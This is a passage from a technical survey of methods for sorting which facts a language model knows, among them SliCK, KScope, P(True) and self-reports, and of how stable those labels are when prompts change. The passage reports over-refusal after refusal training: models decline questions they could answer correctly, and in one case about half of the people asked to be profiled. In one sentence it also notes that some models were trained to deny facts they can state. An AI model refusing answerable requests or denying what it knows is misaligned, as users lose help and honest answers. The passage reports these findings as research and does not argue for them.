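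*KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed cut-offs with statistical tests. It samples 100 answers to a question across 20 paraphrases. The model reasons before answering and usually chooses among three options. If most replies are invalid, or the choices look like uniform guessing, *KScope* classifies the knowledge as absent. Otherwise, further tests discard the less popular options until one favourite remains, or several that the tests can't separate. A single favourite is "consistent correct" or "consistent wrong", and a tie is "conflicting correct" or "conflicting wrong", depending on whether it includes the right answer. Roughly, "consistent correct" corresponds to known, "consistent wrong" to misbelieved, both kinds of tie to mixed, and absent to unknown.

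The tests pick up differences that a general measure of uncertainty would miss. Shares of 45%, 45% and 10% have almost the same entropy, a standard measure of spread, as shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, but only the second set has a single most common option. However, the tests can apply the label "consistent" to a fairly weak preference. A 62–38 split between two options is enough with 100 samples, and 55–45 would be enough with 1,000, so the label depends partly on the number of samples.

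### SliCK: sorting by open questions

Most studies of this kind check whether the model can produce the answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced a widely used method called SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. (Gekhman also led the 2025 study of hidden knowledge.)

The researchers put each question to PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in ten prompts, each containing four worked examples about the same relation. For every prompt they recorded the greedy answer, formed by taking the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly.

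| Category | Greedy answers right | Sampled answers right | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten | Any number | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some | Any number | 25% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least one | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None | None | 34% | 1.8% |

For example, the capital of Belize's Toledo District is MaybeKnown, because the greedy answer was correct (Punta Gorda) with some prompts and wrong (Belmopan) with others. The share of questions in each category varies greatly by relation. Questions about capitals were 61% HighlyKnown and 8% Unknown, while questions about musicians' record labels were 3% HighlyKnown and 52% Unknown.

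The last column of the table shows how Gekhman and colleagues validated the sort. They fine-tuned the model on questions of this kind, then tested it on others that shared no subjects or answers with the training set. The model couldn't have learned the test facts from fine-tuning, so it had to rely on what it had learned before. Accuracy fell steadily from HighlyKnown to Unknown. Accuracy on Unknown facts never exceeded 3.2%, whichever category the researchers trained on.

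An Unknown label doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Exact matching wrongly rejects some answers. Of 100 answers that failed to match, ten were paraphrases of the reference or were more specific or less specific versions of it. Sampling can also miss a rare answer. If each sample has a 1% chance of being right, all 160 samples will be wrong about 20% of the time. A fact could also be labeled Unknown when the model has hidden knowledge of it, of the kind Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2025.

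Sorting with fewer samples carries more of this risk. *FAITH* (2026) takes six, because a model with at least an even chance of answering correctly would miss all six at most 1.6% of the time. Six misses are therefore strong evidence that the model doesn't usually get the answer right, but a model that gets it right one time in ten would also miss all six 53% of the time.

SliCK also puts misbeliefs and ignorance into the same category. PaLM, when asked where Benedict is (the reference answer is Hubbard County), answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, which looks like guessing. If it had answered Louisiana 170 times, SliCK would still label the fact Unknown. *FAITH* separates the two cases by checking whether all the samples mean the same thing. Validation questions can also separate them if the tester shows the model the wrong answer it favours.

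### Whether P(True) had a fair test

Gekhman and colleagues compared SliCK with a sort based on verdicts. They showed the model each test question with its right answer, measured P(True), and labelled the fact unknown if P(True) fell below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 1. They then checked how many of the "unknown" questions the fine-tuned model answered correctly. When the two methods labelled the same share of facts unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more of the questions labelled unknown by P(True) than of those labelled unknown by SliCK. SliCK was therefore better at finding facts that the model would fail to produce.

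The test favours sorting facts with open questions, because the test itself uses open questions. If a model recognises an answer but can't produce it, P(True) may classify the fact as known, SliCK will classify it as Unknown, and the fine-tuned model will get the question wrong. The test then favours SliCK, even though both methods have described the model correctly. SliCK and the test also both use exact matching, so they share its errors, which adds to SliCK's advantage.

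The researchers also put more effort into SliCK than into P(True). SliCK used 170 answers from ten prompts with worked examples, whereas P(True) used one prompt with none. Kadavath and colleagues had found that base models' P(True) scores are much better with examples. SliCK did worse with fewer than ten prompts, which suggests that P(True) would gain from more prompts too. For P(True), the researchers showed the model only the right answer, so they couldn't correct for answer bias.

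In the 2025 study, by contrast, Gekhman and colleagues found that P(True) ranked candidates better than the probability of producing them did. The two results are compatible, because answer bias can lower the right answer's score below a fixed threshold without changing the order of the candidates. The later study also used instruction-tuned models, which may be better at judging answers on request.

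Gekhman and colleagues call their comparison preliminary. A fairer one would use several prompts with worked examples for P(True), score the right answer relative to distractors, and test the fine-tuned model on both open and validation questions. For now, SliCK is the better choice for predicting which questions a model will fail to answer, but the comparison doesn't show that it is better at finding answers a model would fail to recognise.

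### Asking whether the model knows

A much cheaper way to sort facts is to ask the model "Do you know the answer?" without showing a candidate. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put trivia questions to models and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answers. These are the results for three proprietary models, all since superseded:

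| | GPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| Said it knew | 93% | 96% | 82% |
| Said it knew, among questions it got wrong | 77% | 88% | 53% |
| Answered correctly, among questions it said it didn't know | 54% | 77% | 82% |
| d′ | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The third row is calculated from the published figures. d′ measures how well the model's yes or no separates the questions it answers correctly from those it gets wrong. The replies give some information, but they sort known facts from unknown ones poorly. When Claude said it didn't know an answer, it could still answer correctly 82% of the time. For all three models, labelling every fact as known would have produced fewer errors than relying on the replies, because the models got so few questions wrong.

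Small open-weight models did worse, with a d′ between 0.04 and 0.64. Park and colleagues raised this to between 0.89 and 1.02 by repeatedly changing a model's weights at random and moving them towards the versions that scored best. A version earned two points for a correct answer it labelled known, none for a wrong answer it labelled known, and one for any answer it labelled unknown. The training also changed how many questions some models got right, so the results after training don't measure the original models' knowledge.

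### Choosing fine-tuning data

SliCK's original purpose was to find out what happens when fine-tuning data contains facts that the model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues found that the model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and that as it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong. A linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where accuracy is in percent, k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the same for Unknown facts.

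The formula gives a rough estimate of the loss caused by sorting errors. Suppose a tester builds a training set from facts labelled known, and the model learns all of it. If 22% of the labels are wrong, as in the earlier example with no distractors, the formula predicts a loss of about 3.4 percentage points compared with a clean set. If 7% are wrong, the predicted loss is about 1 point. Stopping the training early avoids most of the loss, because the model has not yet learned many of the Unknown facts.

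A rule that is too strict also hurts accuracy. Training only on HighlyKnown facts gave 40.5% accuracy on the whole test set, compared with 43.6% for MaybeKnown facts. The MaybeKnown examples made the model better at answering other questions that it answered inconsistently. A developer who keeps a fact only when every verdict agrees may discard the most useful facts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use the labels to measure forgetting. For their main experiments they kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts and set aside some HighlyKnown ones for testing. When they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts of each kind, its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they trained it on known facts alone, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%. It is fairly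 safe to call the drop forgetting because the test facts were all HighlyKnown, meaning the model had answered those questions correctly with every prompt.

The same work describes two methods that make filtering less necessary. The first penalises the model for drifting from its earlier output probabilities. This reduced the loss in accuracy to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. The second updates only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens. This kept accuracy at 93% but prevented the model from learning the new facts, and it doesn't require sorting the facts first. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference between similar entities. New facts about invented names that resembled real ones caused a lot of forgetting, while up to a million facts about random identifiers caused almost none.

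Other researchers have changed the number of categories. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) uses five, based on the share of correct completions across several templates. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) uses three and counts how many facts move up or down a category after training. Training on a single new fact moved other facts in both directions. Some of this movement may come from noise in the labels, so such a study should also sort the facts twice before training and report how many change category.

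### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

Developers also use the labels to teach models to decline questions. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early example, splits the training questions by whether the model can answer them, then trains the model to decline those it can't. *R-Tuning* asked each question only once, according to *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024). *TIAR* (2026) samples several answers and uses "I don't know" as the target if none is right.

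Gekhman and colleagues used SliCK's labels to replace the Unknown answers in a training set with "I don't know". Half of the set was Unknown. After training on the modified set, the model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43% right. The replacement made its answers more reliable but lowered the share of all questions that it answered correctly from 43% to about 36%, so it evidently refused some questions that it could have answered.

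Labelling a known fact as unknown contributes to excessive refusal, because it trains the model to withhold a correct answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* identifies two further causes. Questions that the model represents in nearly the same way can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, so it learns to answer one and refuse the other. The model's knowledge also changes during training, so a fact that was unknown at the start may become known while its training target is still "I don't know".

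An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, leave out questions with uncertain labels. They trained a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer would be right, and kept only the quarter of questions on which the probe was most confident. Their main score combines answering questions the original model got right with declining those it got wrong. On trivia questions, dropping the uncertain cases raised this score from 75.7 to 77.1 for Llama 3 8B and from 73.3 to 77.6 for Qwen3 8B. But the score uses a single answer from the original model to decide whether it knew a fact, so it includes the same kind of lucky guesses that the method is meant to remove.

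Training a model to refuse questions may be harder when it has a false belief about the answer than when it doesn't know the answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides wrong answers into those that draw on what a model has learned about the subject and those that don't. Llama refused 82% of new questions of the second kind after training on examples of that kind, but the same approach yielded only 33% for the first kind. This distinction isn't quite the same as the one between misbelieved and unknown facts, but the result suggests that developers should label misbelieved and unknown facts separately and test refusals on each.

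Becker and colleagues removed unknown claims from the training data and replaced some responses with refusals. This raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 36% to 56%, but it halved the number of correct claims, and the model declined to write about 252 of 500 people, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate experiment with a fixed number of refusals, the share of correct claims was 52% when all the claims in the training data were known, 40% when half were, and 39% when none were. The last two results are nearly equal, so a filter for unknown claims may have to be quite accurate before it helps.

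### Testing memory against supplied text

To study knowledge conflicts, researchers give a model a document that contradicts what it has learned, and record whether its answer follows the document or what it learned. Like Sun and colleagues, they first have to establish what the model would answer without the document.

If the "known" group contains lucky guesses, the model will seem easier to mislead than it is. Suppose a false document changes its answer for 30% of the facts it has and 90% of those it lacks. If 22% of the "known" group were lucky guesses, the tester would measure 43%, and if 7% were, 34%. A very strict rule for labeling facts as known could cause the opposite error, because the facts that pass it are probably the ones on which the model is hardest to mislead.

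*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) tests models by keeping each question fixed and changing only the text that comes with it. The text contains the correct facts, leaves out the crucial fact, replaces it with a false one, or includes both the true and false versions. This separates what the model answers alone, what the text says and what is true. Without any text, Llama 3.1 8B could answer 267 of the questions in the false-text condition. When given the false text, it answered only about 12% of these correctly and 20% incorrectly, and mostly declined to answer. With AdaCAD, a method that gives the text more weight the more the text changes the model's predictions, the model was wrong on 70%. An average over all questions would not show how often the model failed on questions it could already answer.

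Xiao and colleagues criticise conflict studies for using one answer to represent a model's memory, since a model split 45–45 between two answers can give the same reply as one with a firm preference. In their experiments, every text supported the right answer. They examined which features of a text, such as its length and its similarity to the question, were associated with a change to "consistent correct". When the model was conflicted about a fact, much the same features mattered whether or not the right answer was among its favourites. Different features mattered when the model was consistently wrong, so a study that groups conflicted and consistently wrong facts together as "unknown" would average over two different patterns.

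## Testing whether the sort survives a change of wording or method

A label such as "known" or "unknown" is of little use if an extra space in the question can change it. Psychologists say a test has parallel-forms reliability when two versions with the same content give the same result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychological research, treats models' sensitivity to word order, punctuation and option labels as a failure of parallel-forms reliability.

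### Six methods and four small changes

The most detailed test of whether such labels are stable comes from Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who proposed subtracting the score of an empty candidate.) They compared six methods of finding questions that a model can't answer:

| Method | When it rejects a question as unknown |
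|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability of the model's answer falls below a threshold |
| Stated confidence | The confidence that the model states falls below a threshold |
| Trained classifier | A classifier that reads the hidden states predicts that the model doesn't know |
| Self-judgement | The model calls its own answer false |
| More information | The model says that it needs more information |
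| None of the above | The model chooses this option when the tester adds it |

In self-judgement, the model answers a validation question about its own answer. The first two methods need a threshold, which the researchers tuned on 1,000 separate questions.

The researchers applied each method to 1,000 test questions from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Then they changed the prompt in four ways that shouldn't affect what a model knows: inserting spaces, introducing typos, shuffling the answer options, or adding one easy worked example at the start, such as "What is 2+2?" The models were Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and four Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

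### Why equal decisions are not enough

Let A1 and A2 be the sets of questions that a method accepts as known in two runs, and R1 and R2 the sets that it rejects. Zhao and colleagues define four measures:

- accepted overlap = |A1 ∩ A2| / |A1 ∪ A2|, the questions accepted in both runs divided by those accepted in at least one;
- rejected overlap = |R1 ∩ R2| / |R1 ∪ R2|;
- the harmonic mean of the two overlaps, 2ar / (a + r), which is low if either of them is low;
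- the share of equal decisions, meaning questions that both runs accept or both reject.

Suppose two runs each mark 50 of 1,000 questions as unknown, but only 10 questions are on both lists:

| | Second run: known | Second run: unknown |
|---|---|---|
| First run: known | 910 | 40 |
| First run: unknown | 40 | 10 |

The runs make the same decision on 920 questions, or 92%. But of the 90 questions on at least one list of unknowns, only 10 are on both, so the rejected overlap is 11%. The accepted overlap is 910/990, or 92%, and the harmonic mean of the two overlaps is 0.20. A developer who used the second list instead of the first to decide which facts to leave out of a training set would leave out mostly different facts.

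Cohen's kappa corrects the share of equal decisions for chance. If the runs reject shares r1 and r2 of the questions, independent decisions would agree on a share

chance = r1 × r2 + (1 − r1)(1 − r2),

and kappa = (equal decisions − chance) / (1 − chance). In the example, chance is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.16. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

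*A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) found the same problem when models labelled song lyrics. On one theme, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini had fairly high raw agreement, but kappa was only 0.34.

Because kappa can be low when one label is rare, some researchers also report a prevalence-adjusted version, as *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) does. With two labels, this version is twice the share of matching decisions, minus one. In the example it would be 0.84, which is "almost perfect" on the usual verbal scale, while a kappa of 0.16 is "slight". The adjusted version is a poor choice here because it only rescales the 92% agreement and again hides the disagreement about which facts are unknown.

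The harmonic mean can be 0 even when two runs agree on almost every question. When Llama 3.2 1B stated its confidence on HellaSwag, the method rejected almost every question both before and after the researchers added spaces. The rejected overlap was 0.999, but the method accepted no question both times, so the harmonic mean was 0. It also isn't corrected for chance, so two runs that each reject a random half of the questions would score about 0.33. No single number is enough, so a tester should publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate any of these measures.

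### How stable self-judgement was

These are the MMLU results for self-judgement in two of the models. The kappas are calculated from the published rejection rates and shares of matching decisions.

| Change to the prompt | Mistral 7B: harmonic mean | Equal decisions | Kappa | Llama 3.1 8B: harmonic mean | Equal decisions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 0.67 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.58 |
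| Typos | 0.67 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 76% | 0.52 |
| Shuffled options | 0.46 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.52 | 68% | 0.36 |
| One example | 0.49 | 66% | 0.32 | 0.40 | 59% | 0.19 |

Even adding spaces changed a fifth of the decisions. Some of these changes may be random, because the models sampled their replies, though at a low temperature. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often two runs of the same prompt agreed.

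The effect of shuffling the options is harder to interpret, because the candidate may have changed too. In self-judgement, the model first answers the question and then judges that answer, so a model that accepts "Paris" in one run and rejects "Lyon" in the next hasn't contradicted itself. Of the questions where Mistral accepted its answer in both orders, it gave the same answer both times for only 53%. That figure may be too low, because the comparison may have been between option letters, which change when the options move, rather than between the answers themselves. It probably was for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose corresponding figure for the token-probability method is 19%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Whichever was compared, a tester can avoid the problem by fixing the candidates in advance.

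A verdict can also be stable without being informative. On the original MMLU prompt, 51% of the answers Mistral accepted were right, as were 49% of those it rejected, so its verdicts carried almost no information about correctness. Yet 80% of them stayed the same when spaces were added. Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts were more informative, with 74% of accepted answers and 55% of rejected answers right.

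### Examples, model size and thresholds

Across all methods on MMLU, the harmonic mean for these two models and OLMo ranged from 0.04 to 0.97. Both extremes came from adding one example to Mistral's prompt. With the token-probability method, the decisions hardly changed (0.97), but when the model was asked whether it needed more information, the rejections were almost entirely different (0.04).

The low figure comes from the worked example, which ended with the question of whether more information was needed and the answer "No". When this example was added to the prompt, Mistral's rejection rate fell from 14% to 1% or less. The example evidently taught the model to answer "No", which is a form of answer bias, so this change was not as harmless as the others.

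Zhao and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably more consistent. For self-judgement by the four Llama models, the harmonic means were:

| Change to the prompt | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Typos | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Shuffled options | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| One example | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The drop to 0.47 for the largest model may be an error. All of its published measures for added spaces are about 70% of those for typos, and the none-of-the-above method shows nearly the same pattern. Including a zero for one of the three runs in each average would have roughly this effect. Without that zero, the 0.47 would be about 0.70, and consistency under spaces and typos would rise steadily with size. Larger models still wouldn't be much more consistent under shuffled options or an added example.

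Tuned thresholds can make a method look less stable than its underlying scores. For stated confidence on HellaSwag, tuning sometimes set the threshold as high as 0.98, which rejected nearly everything, or as low as 0.01, which accepted nearly everything. Replacing unreasonable thresholds with 0.5 raised the harmonic mean from 0.05 to 0.48 after shuffling and from 0.13 to 0.41 after typos. In the typo test, however, the share of equal decisions fell from 87% to 58%, because the two runs were no longer both rejecting almost every question. Self-judgement uses no threshold, so its instability must have other causes.

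The study has further limits as evidence about validation questions. All the questions were multiple-choice, HellaSwag tests common sense more than recall of facts, and five of the six models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test methods in which the model reasons before answering.

### When two methods disagree

The study found that two methods could agree on only 7% of decisions for the same model and questions. This happened, for example, between stated confidence and "none of the above" for Mistral on HellaSwag. The first method rejected 99.4% of the questions and the second rejected 6.8%. At those rates, agreement had to be between 6.2% and 7.4%, whichever questions each method rejected. The 7% therefore shows that the methods set very different cutoffs, but not whether they ranked the questions differently.

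Chance also explains some of the high figures. Mistral's none-of-the-above and more-information methods agreed on 88% of HellaSwag questions, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that they use related signals. But each method rejected less than 7% of the questions, so they would have agreed on about 88% even if their decisions were unrelated.

Comparing methods with similar rejection rates is fairer. On MMLU, Mistral's stated confidence and self-judgement each rejected about half of the questions. They agreed on only 54% (kappa about 0.08), so they did pick out different questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, self-judgement agreed with the other five methods on 51–56% of questions. When one method rejects half of the questions, chance agreement is 50% regardless of how many the other rejects, so these figures are also close to chance.

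Some of the published figures are inconsistent. On MMLU, the trained classifier rejected 63% of Mistral's questions and the "none of the above" method rejected 6%, so the two must have agreed on at least 31%, but the reported agreement is 21%. The kappas calculated here are therefore approximate.

To compare two methods, a tester should choose thresholds that make both mark the same number of facts as unknown, and then calculate kappa. If one method gives only yes or no, the tester can adjust the other's threshold to match its count. A low kappa then means that the methods mark different facts as unknown, rather than different numbers of facts.

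### Fixed answers and newer models

Effects are smaller in tests that hold the answer fixed. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answer trivia questions and then judge their own answers. They kept 99 questions after correcting errors in the reference answers. They call the score P(True), but the model stated it as a number because the researchers had no access to token probabilities. They then asked about the same answers twice more, once with a paraphrase and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong.

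| Model | New wording | Average change in score | Verdicts that crossed a threshold of 0.8 | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% | 0.920 → 0.944 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase or reversed scale | 0.053 and 0.066 | 4.0% and 6.1% | 0.959 → 0.927 and 0.909 |

For DeepSeek, reversing the scale changed the score by 0.043 on average and moved 4.0% of verdicts across the threshold. The 4–9% of decisions that changed is much lower than the 20–41% that Zhao and colleagues found for self-judgement in Mistral and Llama 8B. However, both newer models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. If only ten answers had scored below 0.8, for example, four changes would have replaced a large part of the rejected set. The differences in AUROC are also very uncertain because each model made only eight or nine errors.

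*Look It Up* (2025) found similar stability in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. On 100 questions, the models' stated confidence scores under two equivalent instructions correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Even with a high correlation, one wording could produce higher scores throughout, which would move facts across a fixed threshold. Phalod tried only two prompt variants and found that wording mattered most on multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions.

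In a broader comparison, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways to measure confidence, including P(True), in 11 models on open questions. For most of the methods, the score varied little across prompts that led to equivalent answers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results, because a small change can move a score across a threshold, and because Xia and colleagues excluded cases where the new prompt changed the meaning of the answer.

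The methods did much worse on what Xia and colleagues call sensitivity, which is whether the score changes when the answer's meaning does. The researchers simulated a score that depends only on how hard a question is and ignores the answer. It was almost perfectly calibrated (an error of 0.01) and had an AUROC of 0.83, because answers to easy questions are more often right. Rewording the answer did not change the score at all. But Paris and Lyon would get the same score, which makes this method useless for validation questions. A tester should therefore check both robustness and how much the scores differ between right and wrong candidates for the same fact.

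### When the user believes or knows the answer

So far, the changes to the wording have left out the user's opinion. People often include it, as in "I believe that Lyon is the capital of France. Is that true?" Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested 15 models with a set of questions called KaBLE. They wrote 500 true statements and altered each one slightly to make it false. Then they put every statement into 13 kinds of question, including these:

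| Framing | Question |
|---|---|
| None | Is it true that p? |
| Assertion | p. Is it true that p? |
| Knowledge | I know that p. Is it true that p? |
| Belief | I believe that p. Is it true that p? |
| Belief, with a different question | I believe that p. Do I believe that p? |

Accuracy was 92.1% with cues such as "I know" and 85.7% without them. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that models rely on such cues when they check facts. But this gain doesn't show that the models separated true from false statements any better. Nobody can know something false, so the researchers set no correct answer for "I know that p" when p was false. The higher score could therefore come entirely from a greater tendency to answer yes. For example, if the share of true statements accepted rose from 85.7% to 92.1% and the share of false ones accepted rose from 20% to 31%, sensitivity (d′) would stay the same.

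The last question in the table asks about the user's belief, not whether the statement is true, so the right answer is always yes. Models answered yes for 92.1% of true statements but only 54.4% of false ones. When the false belief was someone else's, as in "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?", they answered yes 80.7% of the time.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this last question with ten newer open-weight models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy on true statements minus accuracy on false ones was 28 percentage points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and −14 for "I seriously doubt". In the five largest models, accuracy on false statements stayed at 73% or higher when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, but dropped by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be 100% confident.

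Nguyen and Salim's explanation is that models check the statement instead of answering the question about the user. When the written reasoning mainly checked the facts, accuracy on false statements was 25%, compared with 76% otherwise. That gap could have come from which prompts happened to lead to fact-checking, so they also changed the instructions. For four verbs such as "believe" and "think", average accuracy on false statements was 48% with the plain prompt, 37% when they required fact-checking and 81% when they forbade it. This second test is much stronger evidence because the statements and questions stayed the same.

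A model that answers "no" to "Do I believe that Lyon is the capital of France?" may therefore be judging whether Lyon is the capital rather than whether the user believes it is. A better test of knowledge asks "Is it true that…?" and doesn't mention the user. To learn how a model treats users who state their beliefs, the tester should put the same right and wrong candidates into each framing and compare d′ or AUROC as well as the two acceptance rates.

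### How many wordings to use

With a single wording, a tester can't estimate how much the result depends on it. If results vary across wordings in a roughly bell-shaped way, the relative error in the estimated standard deviation is about

1 / √(2(m − 1)),

where m is the number of wordings. This is 50% for three wordings, 35% for five and 24% for ten. Five is a reasonable minimum for reporting an average over many facts, and *Truth in Contrast* (2026) uses five ways of introducing a statement as true and five of introducing it as false. Labels for individual facts need more, since a single changed verdict can move a fact to another category. Gekhman and colleagues' SliCK method, for example, did worse with fewer than ten prompts.

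The wordings should differ in ways that might matter, such as the order of the options, the sentence structure and whether the question uses "true" or "correct". Five versions that differ only in punctuation would make the labels look more stable than they are. Translations are a separate test, because a label that changes in translation may reflect the model's command of the language. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) reports large drops in accuracy when the questions were in other languages.

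A model can give different replies to the same prompt, so some of the variation doesn't come from wording. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical replies from a commercial service. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), which tests knowledge of communities that live across national borders, runs each yes-or-no question three times and, in a separate test, reverses the order of "Yes" and "No".

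*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) measures both the standard deviation of a model's probability estimates under one prompt and the typical (root-mean-square) difference between its estimates under two prompts. These were 0.10 and 0.22 for Llama, and 0.09 and 0.07 for GPT at its higher reasoning setting. Two single replies to the same prompt would typically differ by √2 times the standard deviation, or about 0.14 for Llama. If the difference between prompts was also calculated from single replies, changing the prompt had a clear effect on Llama and no visible effect on GPT.

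### Reporting the spread

An average can stay the same while the labels of individual facts change. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 76.3% to 73.7%, so the paper also counts how often a model is right on every paraphrase. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when Mistral judged its own answers. Its score for detecting wrong answers was 0.50 with the original prompt and averaged 0.50 when the prompt was altered with spaces, typos and shuffling, but shuffling changed 37% of its decisions.

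*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites a recommendation by Sclar and colleagues (2024) to report results across several plausible prompt formats. For a sort of 1,000 facts, a report might look like this, with invented numbers:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts labelled known under each of five wordings | 480, 495, 510, 523, 560 |
| Facts labelled known under all five | 410 |
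| Facts labelled known under at least one | 620 |
| Lowest kappa between two wordings | 0.72 |
| Kappa between two runs of the same wording | 0.93 |

The average number of known facts is 514, but 210 facts are known under some wordings and not others. The difference between the two kappas suggests that wording, as well as random variation, causes many of these changes. The tester can also repeat the sort with one wording left out at a time, as *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* does with its groups of prompts. If most of the 210 facts become stable after one wording is removed, the first thing to check is whether that wording changes the question's meaning.

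## Testing whether a yes behaves like a belief

A model can accept Paris as the capital of France however the question is worded, yet also accept Lyon, drop Paris as soon as a user objects, or choose Marseille as the destination when planning a trip to the French capital. Repeating the question would not reveal these failures, so researchers also test whether a model's verdicts are consistent with each other (coherence), whether the model keeps them when a user argues against them (persistence), and whether they affect what it does in other tasks (depth). All of these tests assume that the model answers sincerely, but developers have trained some models to deny facts that they can otherwise state.

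### Credences that cannot all be probabilities

Suppose a model checks three candidate answers for the capital of France, and its yes-no credence is 0.9 for Paris, 0.7 for Lyon and 0.6 for Marseille. At most one of these answers is right, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1, but the credences add up to 2.2. Someone who treated the credences as probabilities would consider €0.90, €0.70 and €0.60 fair prices for three tickets, each paying €1 if its city is the capital. All three tickets would cost €2.20 and pay at most €1, so the buyer would lose at least €1.20 whichever city is the capital.

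Answer bias could produce these numbers even if the model doesn't have three conflicting beliefs. The log-odds are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. If a habit of saying yes had added 1.93 to each, the credences without it would be 0.57, 0.25 and 0.18, which add up to 1, and the model would favour a single answer. A tester should therefore correct for bias before concluding that a model contradicts itself.

Two incompatible answers can't both have a probability above 0.5, so if the tester counts a credence above 0.5 as a yes, the model's credences are incoherent for every fact labelled mixed. Coherence also requires that the credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1, and that a statement get at least as high a credence as any statement that implies it. For example, a model that is 90% sure that a poodle is a dog should be at least 90% sure that a poodle is an animal.

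Coherent verdicts can still be wrong. A model that accepts Lyon and rejects every other city breaks none of these rules.

### How far current models are from coherence

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested these rules on 160 short texts. They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied generators and validators. They compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Exactly one of three labels applied to each text. In one task, for example, the labels were that a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, the researchers asked each model whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

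| Model and score | Average distance of the two credences' sum from 1 | Same verdict on a statement and its negation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 41.7% |

Qwen gave "no" a higher probability than "yes" for both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Difficulty with the word "not" can't fully explain this, because Qwen also gave "yes" too little probability when the question named the other two labels instead. Adding a negated question is therefore a less reliable way to cancel answer bias, because the bias evidently wasn't equally strong in both questions. Jev leaned towards "yes", with credences in the three labels that added up to 1.14 on average rather than 1.

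These questions were about texts in the prompt, so they show little about stored facts. Qwen also answered without reasoning first. Other models can do better. Li and colleagues report that, in an earlier comparison with human judges, GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

Perfect coherence across many rules is probably too strict a standard. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used a probe to estimate probabilities for conditional statements and their parts. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.206% of cases satisfied all four of the study's constraints. It makes more sense to report how far a model's credences are from coherent.

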